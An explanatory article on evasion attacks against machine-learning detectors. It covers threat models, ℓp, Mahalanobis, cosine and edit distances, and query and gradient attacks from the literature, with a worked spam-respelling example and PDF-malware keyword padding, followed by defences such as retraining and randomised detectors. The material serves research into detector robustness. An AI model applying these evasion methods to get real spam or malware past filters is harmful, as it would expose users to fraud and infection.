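# Evasion of learned classifiers and the role of distance and similarity measures

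## What evasion is and where distances enter

Evasion means changing an input so that a learned detector lets it through. For example, a spammer respells words that a mail filter has learned to associate with spam, or a malware author pads a program with harmless content. The message is still spam and the program still does its damage, but the detector no longer flags them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Researchers now call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

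A detector is a classifier that separates inputs to stop from inputs to let through. Software first turns each input, such as a message or file, into a list of numbers called its features. For a message, these might be how often each word occurs. The detector computes a single score from the features and compares it with a threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) write the score as $g(x)$, where $x$ is the list of features. They set the threshold at zero, so an input counts as malicious if $g(x) \ge 0$ and as legitimate if $g(x) < 0$. Subtracting any other threshold from the score gives the same form.

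Evasion changes the input to an already trained detector without changing the detector itself. Poisoning changes the training data so that the detector learns a worse rule.

### What the attacker knows and may change

The difficulty of evasion depends on what the attacker knows about the detector and which changes she can make, and a threat model specifies both.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. She can therefore compute $g(x)$ for as many candidate inputs as she likes without querying the real detector.

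Biggio and colleagues tested one of many versions of the partial-knowledge, or gray-box, setting. Their attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar data, such as legitimate and spam emails from another source, trains a substitute detector on it, and attacks the substitute, hoping that inputs that evade it will also evade the real detector. If she can also send inputs to the real detector, she can label her data with its outputs, which should make the substitute more like it.

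In the black-box setting, an attacker can only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs. A numerical score lets the attacker see whether a small change helped, but if the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can't tell until the label changes. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Real attackers sometimes use much cruder methods than either setting assumes. In a study cited by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation that most research is about.

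The allowed changes also differ by domain. A spammer can rewrite a message almost freely, but Biggio and colleagues point out that someone hiding malware in a PDF file cannot feasibly remove content. Adding content may change several features at once.

### Measures of distance

A metric, or distance in the strict sense, is a function $d$ that assigns a number to every pair of objects and meets four conditions. The number is never negative, it is zero exactly when the two objects are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, which means that a route through a third object is never shorter than the direct one. Many useful measures fail at least one of these conditions. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) notes that "similarity" has no agreed definition; almost any function of two objects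 can be called a similarity.

Most work on evasion measures the size of a change with an ℓp norm. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one number per feature. For $p \ge 1$,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose an attacker changes three features by 3, −4 and 0. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length and gives 5. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit of the ℓp norm as $p$ grows, is the largest absolute change, here 4. The ℓ0 measure counts the altered features and gives 2. It is called a norm by custom but isn't strictly one, because a norm must double when every change doubles, and this count stays the same.

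These measures can rank two changes differently by size. For example, in a 28 by 28 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, one attacker might change 3 pixels by 0.5 each, while another changes all 784 pixels by 0.05 each.

| Measure | 3 pixels by 0.5 | 784 pixels by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | 39.2 |
| ℓ2 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The spread-out change is the smaller of the two only under ℓ∞, but this depends on the size of the per-pixel changes. If the second attacker changes each pixel by less than about 0.031, her change is also smaller under ℓ2. For it to be smaller under ℓ1 too, she would have to change each pixel by less than about 0.0019.

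Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as the three widely used measures for adversarial images. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists ℓ1 alongside them under its older name, Manhattan distance. Each measure limits one aspect of the change and leaves others free. A small ℓ2 norm does not determine how many pixels change or how the change is distributed, and an attack that minimises ℓ0 tends to leave a few conspicuous pixels, as *$L_p$-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out. That paper also objects to ℓ∞ attacks on the grounds that they have to change every pixel. This seems too strong, because the norm limits how much each pixel can change but lets the attacker leave some pixels unchanged.

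Reported figures also depend on easily missed conventions. Carlini and Wagner scale brightness to the range from 0 to 1, so switching a pixel from full-on to full-off is a change of 1 rather than 255. In a colour image, they count a pixel as altered if any of its three colour values differs, so an ℓ0 of 3 can mean that as many as nine values changed.

All the ℓp norms treat every feature alike, and this is awkward when one feature runs into the thousands and another stays in single digits. The Mahalanobis distance deals with that by way of a matrix $M$:

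$$d_M(x,x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}.$$

*A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) explains the Mahalanobis distance as the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation. If the matrix $M$ is written as $L^\top L$, it is the Euclidean distance between $Lx$ and $Lx'$. In the original version, $M$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which rescales each feature by how much it normally varies and corrects for correlation. Later methods learn $M$ from labelled data. If message length and number of links are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 500 characters and 2 links, then two messages that differ by exactly those amounts are at a Mahalanobis distance of √2, or about 1.41, in the original version, and both features contribute equally. The plain Euclidean distance is just over 500, nearly all of it from length.

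*A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) warns that the same name is also used for the squared quantity, without the root, and *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it that way. The square ranks pairs in the same order but is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

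Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature lists and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x,x') = \frac{x^\top x'}{\|x\|_2\,\|x'\|_2}.$$

Pasting a message twice into the same email doubles every word count, but the cosine similarity between the doubled message and the original is still 1. Because a higher cosine means two messages are closer, people often use one minus the cosine as a distance. This distance is not a metric, because the doubled message is at distance zero from the original without being identical to it, and because the triangle inequality can fail.

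The usual measure for strings is edit distance. Its common form, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so "pills" and "p1lls" are 1 apart. The operations can also have different weights, as *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) notes. For example, a substitution can count for more than a deletion.

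### One spam message and three jobs for a distance

A very simple spam filter might store one known spam message, "cheap pills no prescription order today", and use cosine similarity to compare its word counts with those of each incoming message. The filter blocks any message that scores 0.8 or more. A spammer wants to send the same six words again.

The detector's distance is the measure of closeness that the filter uses to decide. An exact copy has a cosine of 1, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "p1lls" for "pills", five of the six words still match, the cosine is 5/6, or 0.83, and the filter still blocks the message. If she also writes "0rder" with a zero, the cosine falls to 0.67 and the message passes. She could instead leave her six words intact and append four ordinary ones, "regards meeting thursday agenda", which lowers the cosine to 0.77 and also lets the message pass.

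A separate measure, called an attack cost, quantifies or limits the spammer's changes. Her two options are equal when measured by word counts. Each respelling removes one word and introduces another, so two respellings change four counts by 1 each, as do four added words, and every ℓp norm of the change is the same. The edit distance is 2 for the respellings and 32 for the additions, counting spaces. Biggio and colleagues limit their simulated attacker to a maximum distance from her original input. They say the choice of measure depends on the application and should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation. For spam, they suggest a cap on the number of words.

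They set the cap so that the message would keep its meaning. This is a third use of distance, as a substitute for judging whether the changed input is still the same thing. It can be a poor substitute. Changing "pills" to "hills" and "order" to "older" gives an edit distance of 2, a cosine of 0.67 and four changed word counts, exactly as "p1lls" and "0rder" do. The message gets through the filter, but it no longer offers anything a reader could buy.

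The size of a change and whether the input remains essentially the same can be judged with different measures. Research on images often uses a single ℓp norm for both. Carlini and Wagner do so because earlier work suggests that these norms approximate human perception reasonably well, though they acknowledge that no measure matches it perfectly.

### The smallest change that works

Once an attack cost is in place, one can ask how much change a given input needs. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change, under a stated norm, that alters the classifier's decision on that input. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, Wang and colleagues define it as

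$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

If the classifier already gets the input wrong, the minimum is zero.

The same question applies to edits to the spam message. Changing two letters got it past the filter, so the minimum is at most 2 edits. Deleting the space between "cheap" and "pills" is a single edit. The filter then splits the text into five words, four of which match, and the cosine drops to 0.73, which is low enough to pass. The unedited message is blocked, so the minimum is exactly 1.

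A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that evades the classifier, since a smaller one may exist. A failed attack establishes very little, because a stronger attack might succeed. Defensive distillation, which retrains a neural network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. The older attacks had missed small changes that still worked.

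A proof that no change up to some size can alter a classifier's decision gives a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation, and it covers even changes nobody has thought of. Suppose a detector gives each input the class of its nearest stored example, and a message lies at distance 2 from the nearest spam example and 8 from the nearest legitimate one. By the triangle inequality, a change of size $r$ leaves the message at most $2+r$ from that spam example and at least $8-r$ from every legitimate one. The detector therefore still classifies the message as spam if $2+r < 8-r$, which means $r < 3$. This proven lower bound of 3 is called a certified radius.

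The argument holds only if the attack cost and the detector's distance are the same metric. They differed in the spam filter above, where a single edit lowered the cosine from 1 to 0.73.

For neural networks, finding the exact minimum is often NP-complete, as Wang and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore work with upper and lower bounds. They usually want to know robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a detector classifies correctly even after the worst allowed change, for a stated norm and maximum size. If a detector gets 30 of 100 test inputs wrong, either from the start or after an attack within the limit, and proofs show that it classifies 55 of the others correctly under every allowed change, then its robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%, with 15 inputs undecided. Wang and colleagues report the complements of these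 two figures, which in this example would be a certified robust error of 45% and an empirical robust error of 30%.

The minimal perturbation measures how exposed a detector is, but an attacker may well choose to change the input more. Biggio and colleagues argue that an input that only just crosses the threshold is easy to stop, because the defender need only shift the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore pushes the score as far to the legitimate side as her limit on changes allows.

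## How an attacker searches for an input that passes

An attacker trying to get past a detector faces an optimisation problem. She can minimise the attack cost of an input that the detector lets through, or she can limit the attack cost and minimise the detector's score. How well she can do either depends on what she can observe about the detector and on which measure of attack cost she uses.

### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

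In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a defender. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and loses some for every change she makes to it. The defender gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and he loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam in.

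The filter in this game is naive Bayes, which estimates from past mail how much more likely each word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds the logarithms of these ratios to a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The amount by which the total exceeds the threshold is the message's gap. To get through, the spammer needs changes that together lower the total by at least the gap. Dalvi and colleagues call the message produced by the cheapest such changes the minimum cost camouflage. If even those changes cost more than a delivered message earns, she doesn't change the message.

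Suppose a message has a gap of 3 and the spammer can add any of these four words:

| Word | Lowers the total by | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| linguistics | 2.4 | 11 |
| syntax | 1.5 | 6 |
| verb | 1.0 | 4 |
| noun | 0.6 | 4 |

If she wants to add as few words as possible, she needs two, "linguistics" and any one of the others. If she wants to add as few letters as possible, her best choice is "syntax", "verb" and "noun", which lower the total by 3.1 with 14 letters, while any combination with "linguistics" takes at least 15. The best choice of words therefore depends on how she measures the change to the message, even when the filter and the message stay the same. Finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, because the knapsack problem of filling a bag as profitably as possible is a special case. Dalvi and colleagues round the logarithms to multiples of a fixed step, so that a standard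 technique called dynamic programming can find an answer as precise as the rounding allows.

A defender who knows the spammer's costs can work out what spam will look like after she has disguised it. Write $A(x)$ for the message into which she turns $x$, with $A(x)=x$ if she leaves it alone. The probability that a spam message arrives as $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

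The adjusted filter uses this probability in place of the original one. Summing over every possible original message would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues shorten the sum with a result that requires the attack cost to obey the triangle inequality. If $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise for some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any message partway between the two, so the filter can start from $x'$ and test single changes to it.

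They tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. Each delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer. Adding a word cost her 1 in one scenario and 0.1 per character in another. In a third, she could only replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 each. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message cost the defender ten times as much as missing a spam message.

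| What the spammer does | Missed by the plain filter | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words completely defeated the plain filter, but the adjusted filter undid nearly all of the damage. The adjusted filter also blocked no legitimate messages in the two word-adding scenarios, while the plain filter blocked two. Once the spammer starts disguising her messages, undisguised spam becomes rare, so a message that merely resembles undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

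The set-up strongly favours the defender, though, because each side knows the other's costs exactly and the spammer attacks the old filter without considering that it may have changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions after each round. The adjusted filter still did better than the plain one, but the game never reached a stable state. Words typical of legitimate mail became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and they became evidence of legitimate mail again.

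A game theorist would rather look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists if every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message. In general, there are too many strategies to search. With only ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and $2^{1024}$ possible filters.

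### Learning from the filter's answers

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, give the attacker much less to work with. She can send any input to the detector and see whether it passes, and she starts with one input that the detector flags and one that it lets through. She also has an ideal input $x^0$, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays for each departure from it:

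$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^0|.$$

This is a weighted ℓ1 cost, where $a_i$ is the weight on changing feature $i$ by one unit. For example, removing the product's name should have a higher weight than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek ask whether the attacker can find a passing input whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

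The answer is yes for linear detectors, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, if the features can take any numerical value. The attacker starts from the flagged input and changes one feature at a time to match the passing one. When the decision flips, the feature she just changed must have a non-zero weight. She adjusts that feature by repeated halving until the input is very close to the threshold, then changes it by one unit towards the passing side. Next, she changes each other feature alone until the decision flips. A feature that flips it after a change of 0.5 has twice the weight of the first feature, and one that flips it after a change of 4 has a quarter of the weight.

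Once the attacker knows the classifier's weights, she can minimize cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose an input's score must fall by 6 points to pass, and features A and B have weights 3 and 1. If both cost 1 per unit, changing A by 2 units costs 2 and changing B by 6 units costs 6, so she should change A. If A instead costs 4 per unit, the totals are 8 and 6, so she should change B. Changing both features never costs less than changing the better one alone. Because she only knows the weights approximately, her attack may cost more than the minimum, but by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. She can choose any $\varepsilon>0$, though a smaller $\varepsilon$ takes more queries.

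This method doesn't work with yes/no features, because a word already in the message can't be added again and the attacker has to combine many small changes. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete. Its weight may be so small that it matters only when the other weights add up to exactly the threshold, and finding such a combination is the subset sum problem, which is known to be hard.

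Lowd and Meek nevertheless found a way to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum number of changes without learning the whole filter, provided that every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and lists the words in which it differs from her ideal spam. She undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. Then she tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. She repeats both steps until neither helps. If a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes as hers, each of its changes would have to lower the spam score by more than twice as much on average. The most effective of them could then replace her two least effective changes, and she would already have found that swap.

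Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, using almost 290,000 yes/no features. One was a naive Bayes model and the other a maximum entropy model, which fits the weights differently. The simulated spammer used either a list of 23,000 dictionary words or a list of 1,000 frequent words. The figures are medians over the successful runs.

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
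|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, frequent words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, frequent words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

Every successful run found a message whose cost was at most 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee. But 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy failed at the start, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the classifier's decision. An attacker who has to send an email for each query would also need to send an enormous number, almost 6.5 million in the worst run. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expect domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries considerably.

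Attackers use queries in practice, though less systematically. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) cites a study that found many attackers uploaded their malware to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and modified it until the scanners no longer detected it.

### Searching without mapping the boundary

In Lowd and Meek's method for numerical features, the attacker works out the detector's weights before attacking. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that she can skip this step, and that doing so lets her attack a much larger family of detectors.

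The family consists of detectors for which either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For a linear detector, both sets are convex. For an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed Euclidean distance of typical network traffic, the passing set is convex. For a detector that flags everything within a fixed Euclidean distance of one known attack, the flagged set is convex. If that detector stores several known attacks, neither set is convex in general, and the results don't apply.

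Take a convex flagged side and an ℓ1 cost. The attacker starts from her ideal input $x^0$, which the detector flags. She also has an upper bound on the minimum cost, from some input that she knows will pass, and a lower bound below which everything is flagged. The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a trial cost $C$ between the bounds by taking the square root of their product. For bounds of 1 and 16, $C$ is 4.
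2. Spend all of $C$ on changing a single feature of $x^0$, either up or down. With $D$ features this gives $2D$ trial inputs. Query them one after another.
3. If a trial input passes, stop querying at this cost and make $C$ the new upper bound. Drop every direction in which the detector has flagged the trial input.
4. If the detector flags all the trial inputs, make $C$ the new lower bound.
5. Repeat until the upper bound is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the lower one.

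Convexity justifies both shortcuts. The detector flags $x^0$, so if it also flags a trial input at cost $C$, it flags everything on the line segment between them, and no lower-cost input in that direction will pass. The $2D$ trial inputs are also the corners of the set of all inputs that cost at most $C$. If the detector flags every corner, it flags the whole set, so the attacker can rule out infinitely many inputs with $2D$ queries.

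This is why the attacker can succeed without learning most of the boundary. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the attacker only has to find a passing input close to the one they want to use and establish that no other passing input is much closer.

The number of rounds is

$$L=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(\text{upper bound}/\text{lower bound})}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil .$$

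With bounds of 1 and 16 and a target of 1% above the minimum, the search takes 9 rounds, and so at most 18,000 queries for 1,000 features. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that narrows the bounds along one direction for several steps before it checks the others. Its number of queries grows as $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$ instead of $L\,D$, and they prove that it needs at most about 14,000 in this example. No method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries, or 1,000 here, so the room for further improvement is limited.

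If the attacker can't change a feature, she leaves its directions out of the search. A feature that she can change without adding to her cost is harder to handle, because a passing input might lie arbitrarily far away along it, and the search is no longer guaranteed to find an input whose cost is close to the minimum.

Other attack costs can make the problem far harder. Suppose the attacker measures her changes by Euclidean length and has found that the detector flags all $2D$ single-feature changes of length 1. The flagged set must contain everything between those points, but they are the corners of an ℓ1 ball, and the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside it has a radius of only $1/\sqrt{D}$. With 100 features, the cheapest passing input could cost anything from 0.1 to 1. Querying more directions narrows this range, but the number of directions required grows exponentially. Nelson and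 colleagues prove that for an ℓ2 cost and a convex flagged side, any method needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case, as long as the starting bounds don't already give the accuracy she wants. For 100 features and a target of 10% above the minimum, this is more than $10^{37}$. Even a passing input at twice the minimum cost takes over a million queries. She can still use the single-feature search, but it only guarantees a result within a factor of $\sqrt{D}$ of the minimum, which is 10 in this case. For an ℓ∞ cost the factor is $D$.

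If the passing side is convex instead, checking corners doesn't work, because the passing set can cut into the cost ball without touching any of its corners. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method for this case. Starting from a known passing input, the attacker takes a random walk through the passing set to collect a sample of points. If one of them is within the trial cost, the search at that cost ends. Otherwise she cuts the set through the middle of the sample and keeps the part towards $x^0$. With high probability, this removes at least a third of the volume. After enough cuts, she either finds a point within the trial cost or can conclude that there almost certainly isn't one. The method works for every ℓp cost with $p\ge1$.

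| Attack cost | Flagged side convex | Passing side convex |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp with $p<1$ | Polynomial, same search as for ℓ1 | Hard in general |
| ℓ1 | Grows as $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$ | Grows roughly as $D^5$ |
| ℓ2 | Exponential in $D$ for any fixed accuracy | Grows roughly as $D^5$ |
| ℓ∞ | Exponential in $D$ for anything closer than twice the minimum | Grows roughly as $D^5$ |

Only ℓ1 distance allows an efficient search whichever side is convex, and an attacker who doesn't know which side that is can run both searches. The exponential results are for the worst-case convex flagged set, so some detectors can still be searched efficiently under other distances. For example, a linear detector's passing side is also convex, so an attacker can use the randomised method with ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

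It is generous to call $D^5$ efficient, since it is already $10^{10}$ at 100 features. The theory also assumes the attacker can query any point in feature space, while a spammer has to send an actual email. The ℓ1 search makes its entire change in one feature, but there may be no sensible email that contains one word 400 times, and a word count can't be negative. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that turning a list of features back into a real object is generally difficult.

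### Following the score downhill

Biggio and colleagues studied detectors, including neural networks, without assuming a particular form. Their attacker minimises the detector's score $g(x)$, or a substitute's estimate $\hat g(x)$ of it, while keeping $x$ within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of her original input.

She does this by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each feature, so she takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step takes her beyond $d_{\max}$, she moves back to the edge of the allowed region. When features must be whole numbers, as word counts are, she picks the allowed change that lines up best with the direction of steepest descent.

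Plain descent can fail because a detector learns its scores from examples, and little constrains those scores in regions without examples. The attacker may end up in such a region and get stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still above the threshold. If she is using a substitute detector, an input that passes it may also not pass the real one, because two detectors that agree about ordinary inputs can disagree widely about strange ones.

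Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the attacker for staying near known legitimate examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$. She now minimises

$$\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d(x,x_i)/h}\quad\text{such that}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around $x$. With $h=10$, a legitimate example at distance 10 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 50 contributes less than 0.01. The setting $\lambda$ determines the sum's weight relative to the score, and $\lambda=0$ gives plain descent. The experiments use ℓ1 distance both to limit the attacker's changes and to measure how close she is to legitimate examples. The extra term makes her route less direct, so she may need more changes to reach a given score, but her final input is more likely to pass.

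They show the effect on handwritten digits, where the attacker alters a 3 until the detector classifies it as a 7. The detector is a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and they trained it on 100 images. The attacker could change the brightness by 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to switching about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Plain descent soon produced an image that the detector classified as a 7, though it barely resembled one. With $\lambda=10$ the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

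Biggio and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50, so the ℓ1 distance was the number added. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

With plain gradient descent and full knowledge of the detector, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade the linear detector almost every time. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack adds the most useful keyword up to its limit of 100, then moves to the next. The most useful keyword was usually "/Linearized", which is found mainly in legitimate files. Support vector machines with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

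Neural networks seemed much more robust because the attack was weak against them. Their score is almost flat far from the boundary, so for many malicious files the descent never got started. The density term ($\lambda=500$) gave the attacker a direction to follow even where the score did not, and she evaded the networks far more often. Against linear detectors, the same term hindered her by leading her away from a direct route that already worked.

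The attacker's limited knowledge gave the defender little protection. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on, did nearly as well with plain descent as one who had full knowledge of the real detector.

### Replies that anticipate the attacker

Biggio and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary tightly around the legitimate examples, so that the detector flags anything in a region with no legitimate examples. The attacker then has to imitate legitimate inputs closely, which may be impossible if her file has to contain a working exploit. This probably causes more false alarms, because unusual but harmless files also lie in such regions.

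A more general approach is to choose the detector with the attacker's response already in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer applied such games to adversarial prediction problems in 2011. The formulation in Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, shows what the defender has to solve. If $\beta$ stands for the detector's parameters and $O(\beta,x)$ for the input into which an attacker turns $x$ when she faces that detector, the defender wants to minimise

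$$\sum_{\text{legitimate }x}\text{loss}_\beta(x)\;+\;\sum_{\text{malicious }x}\text{loss}_\beta\big(O(\beta,x)\big),$$

plus the usual penalty on overly complicated detectors. The trouble is that $O$ changes whenever $\beta$ does, so each candidate detector brings a new attack problem with it. According to Li and colleagues, a general method that two of them had developed earlier could handle only 10 to 30 features. Lowd and Meek's spam filters had almost 290,000.

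Retraining is much simpler. The defender trains a detector, attacks it with his own malicious examples, adds the resulting inputs to the training data, labeled "malicious", and trains again. He stops when the attack produces nothing new, which took 5 to 20 rounds in experiments by Li and colleagues. On a set of Enron emails with 30 yes/no features, retraining did nearly as well as the game-theoretic method and took far less computing time.

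They also explain why the loop works. When it ends, the training data already contain the version of each malicious example that the attacker would use against the final detector. The detector's total loss on the training data is therefore at least as large as its loss on the original examples under attack, so keeping the training loss low also limits the loss under attack.

This guarantee covers only the training examples and only the attack that the defender simulated. Finding the best evasion is NP-hard in many models, so the defender normally has to simulate an approximate attack, and a real attacker may find a better evasion. The defender also loses the guarantee if he removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and legitimate data.

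The defender can also make the detector less predictable. Yang and Chen observe that detectors tend to rely on a few informative features, so an attacker knows what to change. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on a spam dataset with 57 features. Nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the 100 trees. They propose building a more varied pool of trees by penalising features that are easy to exploit, then using a random subset of the pool for each message.

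In their worked example, a spammer can fool a single tree by reducing the share of dollar signs in her message. She has to change two features to win a majority among three trees, and three features if the filter uses only two of the trees and lets a message through only when both accept it. Part of this last gain comes from requiring both trees to agree, which is stricter than a majority vote, rather than from randomness. The stricter rule will also tend to block more legitimate mail.

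Yang and Chen also describe earlier theoretical work on how a defender should choose among several classifiers. The best policy was either to pick one uniformly at random or to always use the most accurate one, depending on how much accuracy matters relative to robustness. Randomness interferes with the query methods, since Nelson and colleagues assume that a detector always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this would multiply the number of queries she needs. Lowd and Meek did not settle how well their approach would work against a noisy filter, or against one that is retrained during the attacker's search.

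## Linear and kernel detectors

For a linear detector, an exact formula gives the smallest change to an input that evades detection, and the defender can use it to decide how to train the detector. A kernel detector, which scores an input by its similarity to stored examples, has no such formula, so it is harder to tell whether evasion is difficult or only that particular attack fails.

### The cheapest evasion of a linear detector

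With $w$ for the list of weights and $b$ for a constant, a linear detector's score is

$$g(x)=w^\top x+b.$$

Suppose the detector flags scores of zero or above, and an input has a score of $m>0$, its margin above the threshold. Adding a change $\delta$ to any input changes its score by $w^\top\delta$. To evade detection, the attacker must lower the score by more than $m$.

The most she can lower the score per unit of attack cost is the dual norm of the weights, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define as

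$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta .$$

At a cost of $c$ she can lower the score by at most $c\,\|w\|_*$, so the cheapest evasion costs

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_*}.$$

With an ℓ1 cost, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does, so the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. With an ℓ∞ cost, she can change every feature by the full amount, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is their ℓ1 norm. With an ℓ2 cost, she changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the dual norm is also ℓ2.

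Take two detectors that both give an input a margin of 3. One has weights (3, 0, 0) and the other (1, 1, 1).

| Attack cost | Cheapest evasion, weights (3, 0, 0) | Cheapest evasion, weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| ℓ2 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/√3 = 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |

Equal weights do at least as well under every cost here only because both sets of weights add up to 3. If the second detector had weights of 1.73 each and the same margin, its costs would be 1.73 under ℓ1, 1 under ℓ2 and 0.58 under ℓ∞. It would then be harder to evade than the first detector under ℓ1, equally hard under ℓ2 and easier under ℓ∞.

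Making all the weights smaller doesn't by itself make evasion harder. Halving the weights and the constant also halves the margin, so an attacker must still change the input by the same amount.

### Choosing a penalty to match the attack

A support vector machine (SVM) learns its weights by minimising a sum of two terms. With $y_i=+1$ for malicious examples and $-1$ for legitimate ones, the sum is

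$$c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,g(x_i)\big).$$

The second term, the hinge loss, penalises every training example whose score is on the wrong side of the threshold, or on the right side but less than 1 from it. This fixes the scale of the score, so large weights now have a real disadvantage. The first term is usually included to stop the detector from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

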